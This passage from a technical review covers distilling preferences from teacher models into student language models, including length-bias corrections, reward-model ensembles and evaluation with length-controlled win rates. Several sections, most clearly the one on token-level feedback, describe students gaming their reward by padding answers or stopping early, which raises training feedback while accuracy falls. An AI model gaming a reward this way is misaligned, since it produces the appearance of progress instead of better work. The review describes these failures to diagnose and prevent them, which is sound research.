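If no single teacher is reliable, a developer can require the student to do well according to several. Fisch and colleagues measure the student's gain under each reward model as its average reward minus the reference model's. They then take what is called a pessimistic approach and look for the student with the highest gain under whichever reward model gives it the lowest gain, minus the usual penalty for distance from the reference model.

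In the running example, suppose a second reward model scores responses A, B, C and D at 2.6, 3.0, 3.5 and 2.4. If the reference model writes the four responses equally often, its average score is 2.925 under the first reward model and 2.875 under the second.

| The student always writes | Gain, first reward model | Gain, second reward model | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.925 | −0.275 | −0.925 |
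| B | −0.225 | 0.125 | −0.225 |
| C | 0.475 | 0.625 | 0.475 |
| D | 0.675 | −0.475 | −0.475 |

D is the best choice under the first reward model, but C is much safer. The distance penalty is the same in all four rows, so it does not affect this comparison.

The loss Fisch and colleagues derive for training looks different. For each batch, it calculates the margin-matching loss against every reward model and uses only the smallest. It then adds a penalty that grows when the student gives low probability to responses the reference model would often write. The student therefore matches the reward model it already fits best, and the caution comes from the penalty. Even when training uses only one reward model, the penalty guards against others with similar margins.

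Taking the smallest loss requires the reward models' scores to be on a common scale. Otherwise, the reward model whose scores have the smallest scale would tend to have the smallest loss at the start of training and would be selected regardless of its quality. Dividing each reward model's scores by its own fitted temperature avoids this.

The choice of reward models matters just as much. A set that is too small may contain no model close to what people want, but if the set is too large, almost every change to the student lowers its rating under at least one model, and the student stays near the reference model. To guard against length bias, Fisch and colleagues built a set of five reward models, each trained on a different selection of the preference data, in which the longer response won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time. They also tried a set of checkpoints from a single reward model's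 training, which brought no benefit, perhaps because the checkpoints made much the same mistakes.

A set of reward models designed around length offers little protection against other faults. If the raters behind all five models liked flattery, every model would give a flattering response a higher score, so its worst-case score would rise too.

### Access, labels and shared errors

The methods differ in what a developer must have before using them.

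| Correction | Access to the teacher | Extra data or models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice selection | Token probabilities | None |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | None, but one query per response |
| Anchored grading | Text output | None, but several more queries per pair |
| Pull towards reference scores | Probability of every possible score | A reference score for every training example |
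| Calibration on source prompts | Weights, or a copy that can be trained | A verifier for the source prompts |
| Pessimistic set of reward models | Scores | Several reward models with different faults |

Some paid services do not provide token probabilities, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. A developer can approximate selection probabilities by asking the teacher the same question 50 times and counting the answers. Adding a small number to every count keeps a response the teacher never selected from scoring minus infinity.

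Getting a second judgement is easier than ensuring that its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose two judgements are each wrong on 20% of pairs. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of pairs and both are wrong on 4%, so when they agree they are wrong only about 6% of the time. If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree and are still wrong 20% of the time. Adding their scores together then corrects none of the errors and can widen the margins on the pairs they get wrong.

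PAD, P(True) and anchored grading are the most vulnerable to errors shared by both judgements, because both come from the same model. A teacher that has learned a false date may assign it a high probability in a text, select it from a list and confirm it when asked. Taking the second judgement from another developer's model may help, though models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. Where the task allows it, running a program's tests or checking a calculation gives more independent evidence.

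A developer can estimate how many errors two judgements share by having raters label 200 pairs on which the judgements agree. If the raters disagree with both judgements on 20% of these pairs, the estimate is accurate to within about 6 percentage points. No weighting of the two judgements can correct these shared errors, so the developer should choose α using pairs on which the judgements disagree. Raters should look up the answers to factual questions, since they may share a popular misconception with the judgements.

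## How to test the student, and what experiments found

Corrected scores can agree better with human raters and still fail to produce a better student. The loss may discard the improvement, or the student may exploit a flaw that the audit missed. A correction can also appear to help only because it made the scores larger, which strengthened the training signal. A developer has to train several students and compare them to distinguish these possibilities.

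### A fair comparison

All students should start from the same model and train with the same loss on the same responses, so that only the scores differ. Each version of the scores needs its own short search for β, using prompts that are not in the final test. Fisch and colleagues found that the best β for their DPO-based methods fell as the length bias in the training pairs rose, so changing the data can also require a new search.

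Two further runs help to explain any improvement.

| Run | Scores | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | As the teacher gave them | Starting point |
| Scale-only | Raw scores, multiplied until their spread equals that of the corrected scores | Effect of a stronger or weaker signal |
| Order-only | Raw values, reassigned in the corrected order | Effect of the new order |
| Corrected | Full correction | All effects together |

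If the raw scores have a typical spread of 0.05 within a prompt and the corrected ones 0.6, the scale-only run multiplies the raw scores by 12. If the student from this run does as well as the one trained on corrected scores, the correction only strengthened the signal. In the running example, the full length correction ranked the responses A, C, B, D, so the order-only run gives A the highest raw score, 3.6, followed by C with 3.4, B with 2.7 and D with 2.0. DPO on the best and worst responses needs neither control because it ignores the size of the scores.

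The judge that compares the students should come from a different model family than the teacher. If both score confident wording too highly, the judge will reward the student for learning to write that way. A few hundred comparisons by human raters can help check the judge, as can tests with known answers, such as mathematics problems or programs that must run.

Small differences in win rate are weak evidence that one student is better than another. AlpacaEval, a common test set, has 805 instructions, so sampling error alone can move a win rate near 50% by about 3.5 points in either direction. Training also adds noise, so it is worth training each version two or three times with different random seeds.

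Every win rate should be reported with the average output length. The share of answers that reach the length limit is also worth reporting, because the average can hide a few very long answers.

### How the length-controlled win rate works

A judge that likes long answers will prefer a student that has merely become wordier. The length-controlled win rate of Dubois and colleagues estimates how often the student would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. It starts with a logistic regression on the judge's verdicts. For each instruction x, the log-odds that the student beats the baseline are

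a + b·tanh(Δℓ(x)/s) + c·d(x).

Here a is the student's general advantage, Δℓ(x) is the length of the student's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the effect of length levels off when the difference is very large. The last term accounts for models tending to do better against the baseline on some instructions than on others. In that term, d(x) is the instruction's difficulty in this sense, estimated from many models, and c is how strongly it affects this student.

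To remove the effect of length, one deletes the middle term and averages the predicted probabilities over all instructions:

length-controlled win rate = average of σ(a + c·d(x)).

Suppose a = 0.2 and b = 0.4. Consider an instruction of average difficulty (d = 0) on which the student's answer is one standard deviation longer. With the length term, the log-odds are 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.76 = 0.50, or a win probability of 62%. Without the length term, the win probability is 55%.

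The adjustment seems to work reasonably well for ranking models. Using a GPT-4 judge, Huang and colleagues found that controlling for length reduced gameability, the sensitivity of win rates to requests for detailed or concise answers, from 27.9% to 11.0%. It also raised the rank correlation with users' votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.927 to 0.975 for the February 2024 ranking, but only from 0.944 to 0.953 for the August 2024 one.

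The metric is less reliable when nearly all the student's answers are longer than the baseline's, because the regression then has few answers of equal length to fit and must extrapolate. The adjustment also removes credit for useful detail, and it doesn't correct the judge's other biases, such as scoring answers with lists higher.

A test of length-corrected scores has another weakness, because both the correction and the metric treat the effect of length on a score as something to remove. If longer answers really are better on some prompts, the correction may train the student to leave out useful content, and the metric may not penalize the omission. Raters who check answers for completeness can detect this error.

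### A second judgement for likelihood scores

Gu and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on correcting likelihood scores. They used Gemma-2-9B as the teacher and Gemma-2-2B as the student. They trained the student on about 60,000 prompts, with four of its own responses to each, and used Llama-3.1-70B to judge the results. Before training, the student had a length-controlled win rate of 39.51% on AlpacaEval. The next table shows its win rate after training on average log-likelihoods alone and after training on scores that also included the teacher's multiple-choice selection.

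| Training loss | Likelihood only | With the correction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted ranking | 40.36% | 46.13% | 5.8 |
| Probabilities of all rankings | 41.59% | 49.62% | 8.0 |

Without the correction, neither student improved by more than the test's sampling error. The teacher's uncorrected likelihoods gave the students almost no useful information about quality. As the weight α on the selection increased, the win rate rose until α = 0.8 and did not improve further. This sweep used AlpacaEval itself, so the best α may differ elsewhere.

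Gu and colleagues also trained students with simpler methods that choose or rank responses by their multiple-choice scores. Plain DPO reached 43.77%, about two points above the more elaborate loss trained on uncorrected likelihoods. A ranking method called PRO reached 45.87%. Methods that imitate the teacher's text or token probabilities reached 41.67% to 42.97%. A developer with limited time would therefore do better to improve the scores before the loss.

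The comparison lacks a run that only rescales the teacher's scores, even though the correction considerably increases the differences between them. Tuning β cannot replace such a run, because the method multiplies the teacher's and the student's scores by the same β. For any β, the two distributions agree exactly when the student's margins in average log-likelihood equal the teacher's margins. Changing that target requires rescaling the teacher's scores alone. Gu and colleagues also report no separate search for β in this comparison.

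The sorted-ranking loss uses the teacher's scores only to order the responses, so the scale of the scores cannot affect the student. The 5.8-point gain in that row must therefore come from a better order. The larger gain in the other row could come partly from better margins, a stronger signal, or both.

Other second judgements helped less. The next table compares the students trained with three of them, using the full distribution of rankings. It also repeats how often each judgement agreed with human preferences and how often it favoured the longer response.

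| Second judgement | Agreement with people | Longer response preferred | Student's win rate, AlpacaEval | Student's win rate, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 68.21% | 65% | 49.62% | 59.50% |
| P(True), all responses shown | 67.75% | 76% | 48.59% | 57.74% |
| P(True), one response shown | 61.27% | 52% | 44.09% | 53.96% |

Scoring methods that agreed more with people produced better students. The method whose preferences were split most evenly between long and short responses produced the weakest student. Three methods are too few to establish a rule, and the scale of the scores may again have played a part, since P(True) gives the student a weak signal when most probabilities are close to 1.

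The multiple-choice student's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, is 59.50% in this comparison but 60.00% in the paper's main results. The lower figure matches the student's raw win rate on AlpacaEval exactly, which suggests a copying error. The three methods rank in the same order with either figure.

#### Did the students become wordier?

Gu and colleagues report win rates with and without length control, but not the length of the answers. Comparing the two rates gives indirect evidence of length, because a raw rate well above the controlled one usually means that the judge gave credit for longer answers.

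| Gemma model | Length-controlled | Raw | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 9B | 55.27% | 42.50% | −12.8 |
| Student before training | 39.51% | 41.99% | 2.5 |
| Student, DPO | 43.77% | 54.02% | 10.3 |
| Student, sorted ranking | 46.13% | 57.94% | 11.8 |
| Student, all rankings | 49.62% | 59.50% | 9.9 |

With all three methods, the students' raw rates were about ten points higher than their length-controlled rates, so the students probably learned to write longer answers than both the baseline and their own teacher. The best student beats its teacher by 17 points on the raw rates but trails it by nearly 6 with length control, so anyone who saw only the raw rates would draw the wrong conclusion about which model writes better.

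A second experiment, in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama student, did not show the same signs. The best student had a raw win rate of 32.55% and a controlled win rate of 33.61%. Yet the Llama teacher's multiple-choice selection favoured the longer response in 75% of test pairs, more often than the Gemma teacher's did. A teacher's preference for length on benchmark pairs does not reliably predict what will happen to a particular student, perhaps because the student's own responses to a prompt differ less in length than the benchmark pairs do.

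#### The choice of teacher

Changing the teacher had a larger effect than changing the loss. When Gemma-2-9B replaced the Llama teacher, the Llama student's controlled win rate rose from 33.61% to 51.96%. With the Gemma teacher, plain DPO reached 49.42%, so the loss accounted for only 2.5 points. The Gemma-2-2B student reached 51.93% with DPO and a 27-billion-parameter teacher, higher than with the full method and the 9-billion-parameter teacher.

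The students also kept their ability in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the Gemma student's accuracy rose from 51.63% to 59.29%, compared with 57.07% after DPO. The training prompts included some mathematics, so this result is weak evidence about whether students keep skills that were absent from the data.

### Length-corrected scores with DPO

Huang and colleagues trained two students, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with each of two reward models, FsfairX and GRM. Each student first wrote five responses to each of about 60,000 instructions. The researchers scored these responses, corrected the scores for length, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each instruction as a DPO pair.

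The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval for different correction strengths γ, where 0 means raw scores and 1 means subtracting the whole trend. The last column shows the result of a fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character.

| Student and reward model | Before | γ = 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, FsfairX | 23.91 | 41.82 | 42.59 | 46.39 | 48.12 | 50.25 | 51.37 | 49.98 |
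| Llama, GRM | 23.91 | 41.00 | 43.54 | 46.44 | 49.76 | 49.61 | 50.49 | 48.41 |
| Gemma, FsfairX | 46.96 | 62.79 | 63.96 | 62.69 | 67.57 | 68.87 | 69.54 | 67.46 |
| Gemma, GRM | 46.96 | 63.21 | 67.23 | 66.95 | 67.27 | 68.27 | 70.45 | 66.28 |

With DPO, full correction raised the win rate by 6.8 to 9.6 points over raw scores. Scale cannot explain these gains. The best result in every row was at the top of the range tested, so values above 1 might have raised the win rate further. They might not have produced better answers, though, because the metric relies on the same assumption as the correction.

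The results change unevenly as the correction strength γ increases. For Gemma with FsfairX, the win rate fell slightly at γ = 0.4, and the student's answers grew to 2,570 characters, longer than with no correction. A stronger correction should not lengthen answers, so this is probably noise from training or from the selection of pairs. Differences of a point or two between neighbouring columns deserve little weight.

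The fixed penalty performed well for such a simple method. For Llama, it achieved 85% of the regression's gain with FsfairX and 78% with GRM, but for Gemma it achieved only 69% and 42%, respectively. About 80% of the response pairs differed in length by less than 600 characters, so the penalty rarely changed a margin by more than 0.6 points.

Average answer lengths help to explain what the students learned. The next table gives these lengths in characters, followed by the average score on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following.

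| Student and reward model | Before | Raw scores | Penalty | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, FsfairX | 1,967; 62.69 | 2,404; 60.45 | 1,989; 61.75 | 1,867; 61.94 |
| Llama, GRM | 1,967; 62.69 | 2,438; 60.94 | 1,996; 62.11 | 1,858; 61.83 |
| Gemma, FsfairX | 1,521; 63.69 | 2,365; 58.88 | 1,491; 60.52 | 1,798; 60.79 |
| Gemma, GRM | 1,521; 63.69 | 2,106; 55.28 | 1,426; 57.28 | 1,780; 58.31 |

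Training on raw scores lengthened the answers by 22% to 55%. The penalty brought them back to about their original length or shorter. With regression, the Gemma students wrote answers about 300 characters longer than with the penalty, yet they won more often, so shorter answers alone don't explain the gains.

Every trained student scored lower on the benchmarks than the model it started from, and the correction reduced this loss without removing it. Gemma with GRM lost 8.4 points with raw scores and 5.4 with regression. Huang and colleagues suspect that the higher learning rate they used for Gemma worsened its losses. A judge's win rate and a fixed-benchmark average can evidently move in opposite directions, so a developer who measures only one will miss changes in the other.

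It is uncertain how far these gains carry over to other teachers. Both reward models are among the eight from 2024 in which Huang and colleagues found a strong length bias. Some newer reward models hardly favour longer responses to the same prompt, and applying the same correction to them may bring no benefit or do harm.

### Training pairs with a built-in length bias

Fisch and colleagues varied the bias in the data instead of correcting a finished teacher. They first trained a reward model, which they called the oracle, on human judgements of summaries. They used it to relabel all the preference pairs and, at the end, to grade the students. From the relabelled data they drew seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each, in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, in steps of 10 percentage points. In the full data, the longer summary won 61% of the time.

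For each set, they trained students with DPO and with IPO, an alternative that aims for a fixed margin on every pair. They trained other students to match the margins of either one reward model trained on the same biased set or five reward models trained on selections with different length biases. The students were small PaLM 2 models that had already learned to summarise from human examples.

All the methods improved on the starting model at every level of bias. When the longer summary won half the time or less, every student trained on a reward model's margins beat DPO and IPO, and the set of five reward models generally gave the best result. This was the harder condition, because the oracle tended to favour longer summaries. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, matching a single reward model worked best. Ordinary DPO with an added penalty for drifting from the reference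 model did no better than margin matching, so the graded targets seem to have mattered more than the penalty.

Fisch and colleagues also recorded which of the five reward models each student matched most closely during training. When the student's data favoured short summaries, the closest match was often a reward model trained on data that favoured long ones, and vice versa. The set therefore appears to have worked because it included targets without the bias of the student's own training data.

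The same oracle supplies the students' labels and their final grades, which makes the comparison precise but limits the conclusion. A student could score well by learning the oracle's errors, including its bias toward length, which the grades don't correct for.

The advantage over DPO largely disappeared without an artificial bias. On Anthropic's Helpfulness dataset, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, a student that matched one reward model won 48.2% of comparisons with a DPO student and lost 48.2%. A student that matched five reward models won 49.7% and lost 46.9%. Against the model before preference training, these two students won 65.6% and 65.8% of comparisons, and the DPO student won 64.2%. On the summaries, the advantage over DPO was significant at shares of 50% or less and above 60%, on either side of the natural share of 61%. When preference labels have no strong bias, a reward model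 trained on those same labels seems to add little to DPO.

### When the student is a reward model

A small reward model can be more biased than its teacher. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B as a reward model on the judgements of GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B. They tested it on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which separates content from style. In the easy part of RM-Bench, the correct response has more detail or formatting than the incorrect one, and in the hard part it has less.

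The "choices" rows show students that learned only which response the teacher preferred. Students in the "choices and margins" rows also learned to score the preferred response higher by at least the size of the teacher's preference. The "full method" rows show students trained with edited responses, anchored grades and a loss that preserves their ability to write text. All figures are accuracies in percent.

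| Teacher and training | RewardBench | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, choices | 70.3 | 91.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4o, choices and margins | 70.4 | 90.4 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o, full method | 79.5 | 86.4 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, choices | 71.8 | 89.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, choices and margins | 72.8 | 90.7 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, full method | 80.2 | 87.2 | 34.6 |

GPT-4o chose correctly on 48.2% of the hard pairs, about what chance would give. The student trained on its choices was right on only 13.6%, so it preferred the elaborate wrong answer in most cases. The likely reason is that the training pairs came from models of different families and sizes. If the better models also wrote more elaborately, a small student could learn the style more easily than the content. An audit of the teacher's scores would not have revealed this, so a developer should repeat the length checks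 on the student's own scores.

With GPT-4o as the teacher, the full method more than doubled accuracy on the hard pairs, though accuracy stayed well below 50%. Adding margins alone barely changed the RewardBench results. This comparison does not show how much the anchored grades contributed, because the full method also changed the training pairs and the loss.

In a second setting, Zhou and colleagues used the preference labels already in their dataset. A reward model trained on those labels alone scored 73.8% on RewardBench and 43.2% on the hard pairs. The full method raised RewardBench accuracy to 83.6% with GPT-4o as the teacher and 84.5% with Qwen3-14B, slightly above the teachers' own accuracy. On the hard pairs it scored only 42.0% and 40.5%, so it did not make the reward model more resistant to style.

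### Token-level feedback and runaway length

In on-policy distillation, a fault in the teacher's feedback can show up as a sudden change in the length of the student's answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, studied how this happens by training a student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on mathematics problems. As in *MiniLLM*, the feedback on each token is the log-ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive feedback and lowers that of tokens with negative feedback. The average feedback over a solution can rise even though the solution is no better.

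A student can raise its average feedback per token by padding its answer. Suppose a wrong solution has 200 tokens whose feedback adds up to −100, an average of −0.5. If the student appends 800 filler tokens at −0.01 each, the total falls to −108, but the average rises to about −0.11. The student can also raise the average by stopping early. If the first 20 tokens only restate the problem and average +0.1, while the full solution averages −0.3, the student gets a higher average by ending after the restatement.

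Wang and colleagues observed both failures. In one run, answers grew until they hit the length limit and often no longer contained a final answer. In another, they shrank to brief, safe openings. In both runs, the average feedback kept rising while accuracy fell, so a developer watching only the training objective would mistake this for progress. Averaging over tokens, which *MiniLLM* introduced to counter very short responses, evidently does not prevent either failure.

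The paper tested two ways to reduce the influence of extreme tokens. The first clips the feedback on each token. The second, log-scale compression, shrinks large values but keeps all values in the same order. For example, the common formula sign(a)·log(1 + |a|) turns −8 into −2.2 and hardly changes −0.1.

Clipping weakens the incentive to pad a wrong solution but doesn't remove it. Suppose that ten tokens in the wrong solution have feedback of −8 each and the other 190 add up to −20. Limiting each token to −1 changes the total from −100 to −30 and the average from −0.5 to −0.15. The 800 filler tokens would then improve the average by 0.11 instead of 0.39. Even so, Wang and colleagues report that the remedies eliminated both kinds of length exploitation on seven benchmarks. The students also did better than those trained with unmodified feedback or with reinforcement learning on correct answers.

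In one comparison, a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher trained with reinforcement learning drove the student towards very short answers when clipping was not used. With clipping, the same teacher produced the best of four students.

#### A strong teacher can give misleading feedback

All four students were trained with clipping, and the one with the most capable teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, did worst. That student's accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, stayed near 2%. Clipping limits the size of the feedback but cannot correct its direction.

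To detect such a mismatch, Wang and colleagues compared the teacher's feedback on correct and incorrect solutions by the student:

I = average feedback per token on correct solutions − average feedback per token on incorrect ones.

If correct solutions average −0.30 and incorrect ones −0.20, then I is −0.10, and the teacher discourages correct solutions more than incorrect ones. For the 4-billion-parameter teacher, I stayed below zero throughout. For the teacher of the best student, it began below zero and later became positive, so a negative value at the start is a warning but doesn't prove failure. Two teachers trained without reinforcement learning had values near zero, and their students improved quickly on easier problems and then stopped improving. The check needs only a few hundred solutions with known answers, and repeating it during training takes little compute.

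Gu and colleagues instead found that more capable teachers produced better students. The kind of feedback may explain the difference. A teacher that compares whole responses can recognise a good one even if it would have written something else. With token-level feedback, any difference from the teacher's own wording or method lowers the score, so a capable teacher may penalise a correct solution if it writes or solves problems differently from the student.

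Wang and colleagues also let each model try every problem up to 1,024 times. The untrained student eventually solved about as many problems as the trained ones, which were ahead mainly when they had 64 attempts or fewer. Distillation seems to have made good solutions more frequent without extending the range of problems the student could solve. A developer can tell these two kinds of improvement apart by testing the student with one attempt and again with many.

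### From symptoms to causes

A fault in the student often has several possible causes, and some checks take much less work than retraining. The best first checks are to measure the answers' length and their distance from the reference model, and to read 50 answers from before and after training.

| Symptom in the student | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Answers grow longer; the raw win rate rises but the length-controlled one does not | Scores favour length | Measure score against length within prompts; retrain with γ = 0.5 and 1 |
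| Answers become shorter and omit needed content | Length correction too strong; log-likelihoods summed instead of averaged | Ask raters about completeness; lower γ; inspect the scoring code |
| Answers reach the length limit while training feedback improves | Padding dilutes negative feedback | Plot feedback, length and accuracy together; clip token-level feedback |
| Answers stop after an opening sentence while training feedback improves | Early stopping avoids negative feedback | The same plot; clip or compress the feedback |
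| The student barely changes | β too high; scores too close together; many ties | Measure the distance from the reference model; count ties; lower β |
| Answers become repetitive or nearly identical | β too low; a few extreme margins | Raise β; cap the scores; fit a temperature |
| Preferred responses become less probable during DPO | The loss depends only on the ratio to the rejected response | Track both log-probabilities; try margin matching |
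| Corrected scores do no better than rescaled raw scores | The correction changed only the strength of training | Keep the simpler scores and tune β |
| The judge prefers the student, but accuracy on checked answers falls | Learning rate too high; judge and teacher share errors | Lower the learning rate; use an unrelated judge and human raters |
| A stronger teacher produces a weaker student in on-policy distillation | Teacher penalises the student's correct solutions | Compare feedback on correct and incorrect solutions; try a closer teacher |
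| A small reward model prefers elaborate wrong answers | Style and quality went together in the training pairs | Test pairs with equal style; add minimally edited pairs |
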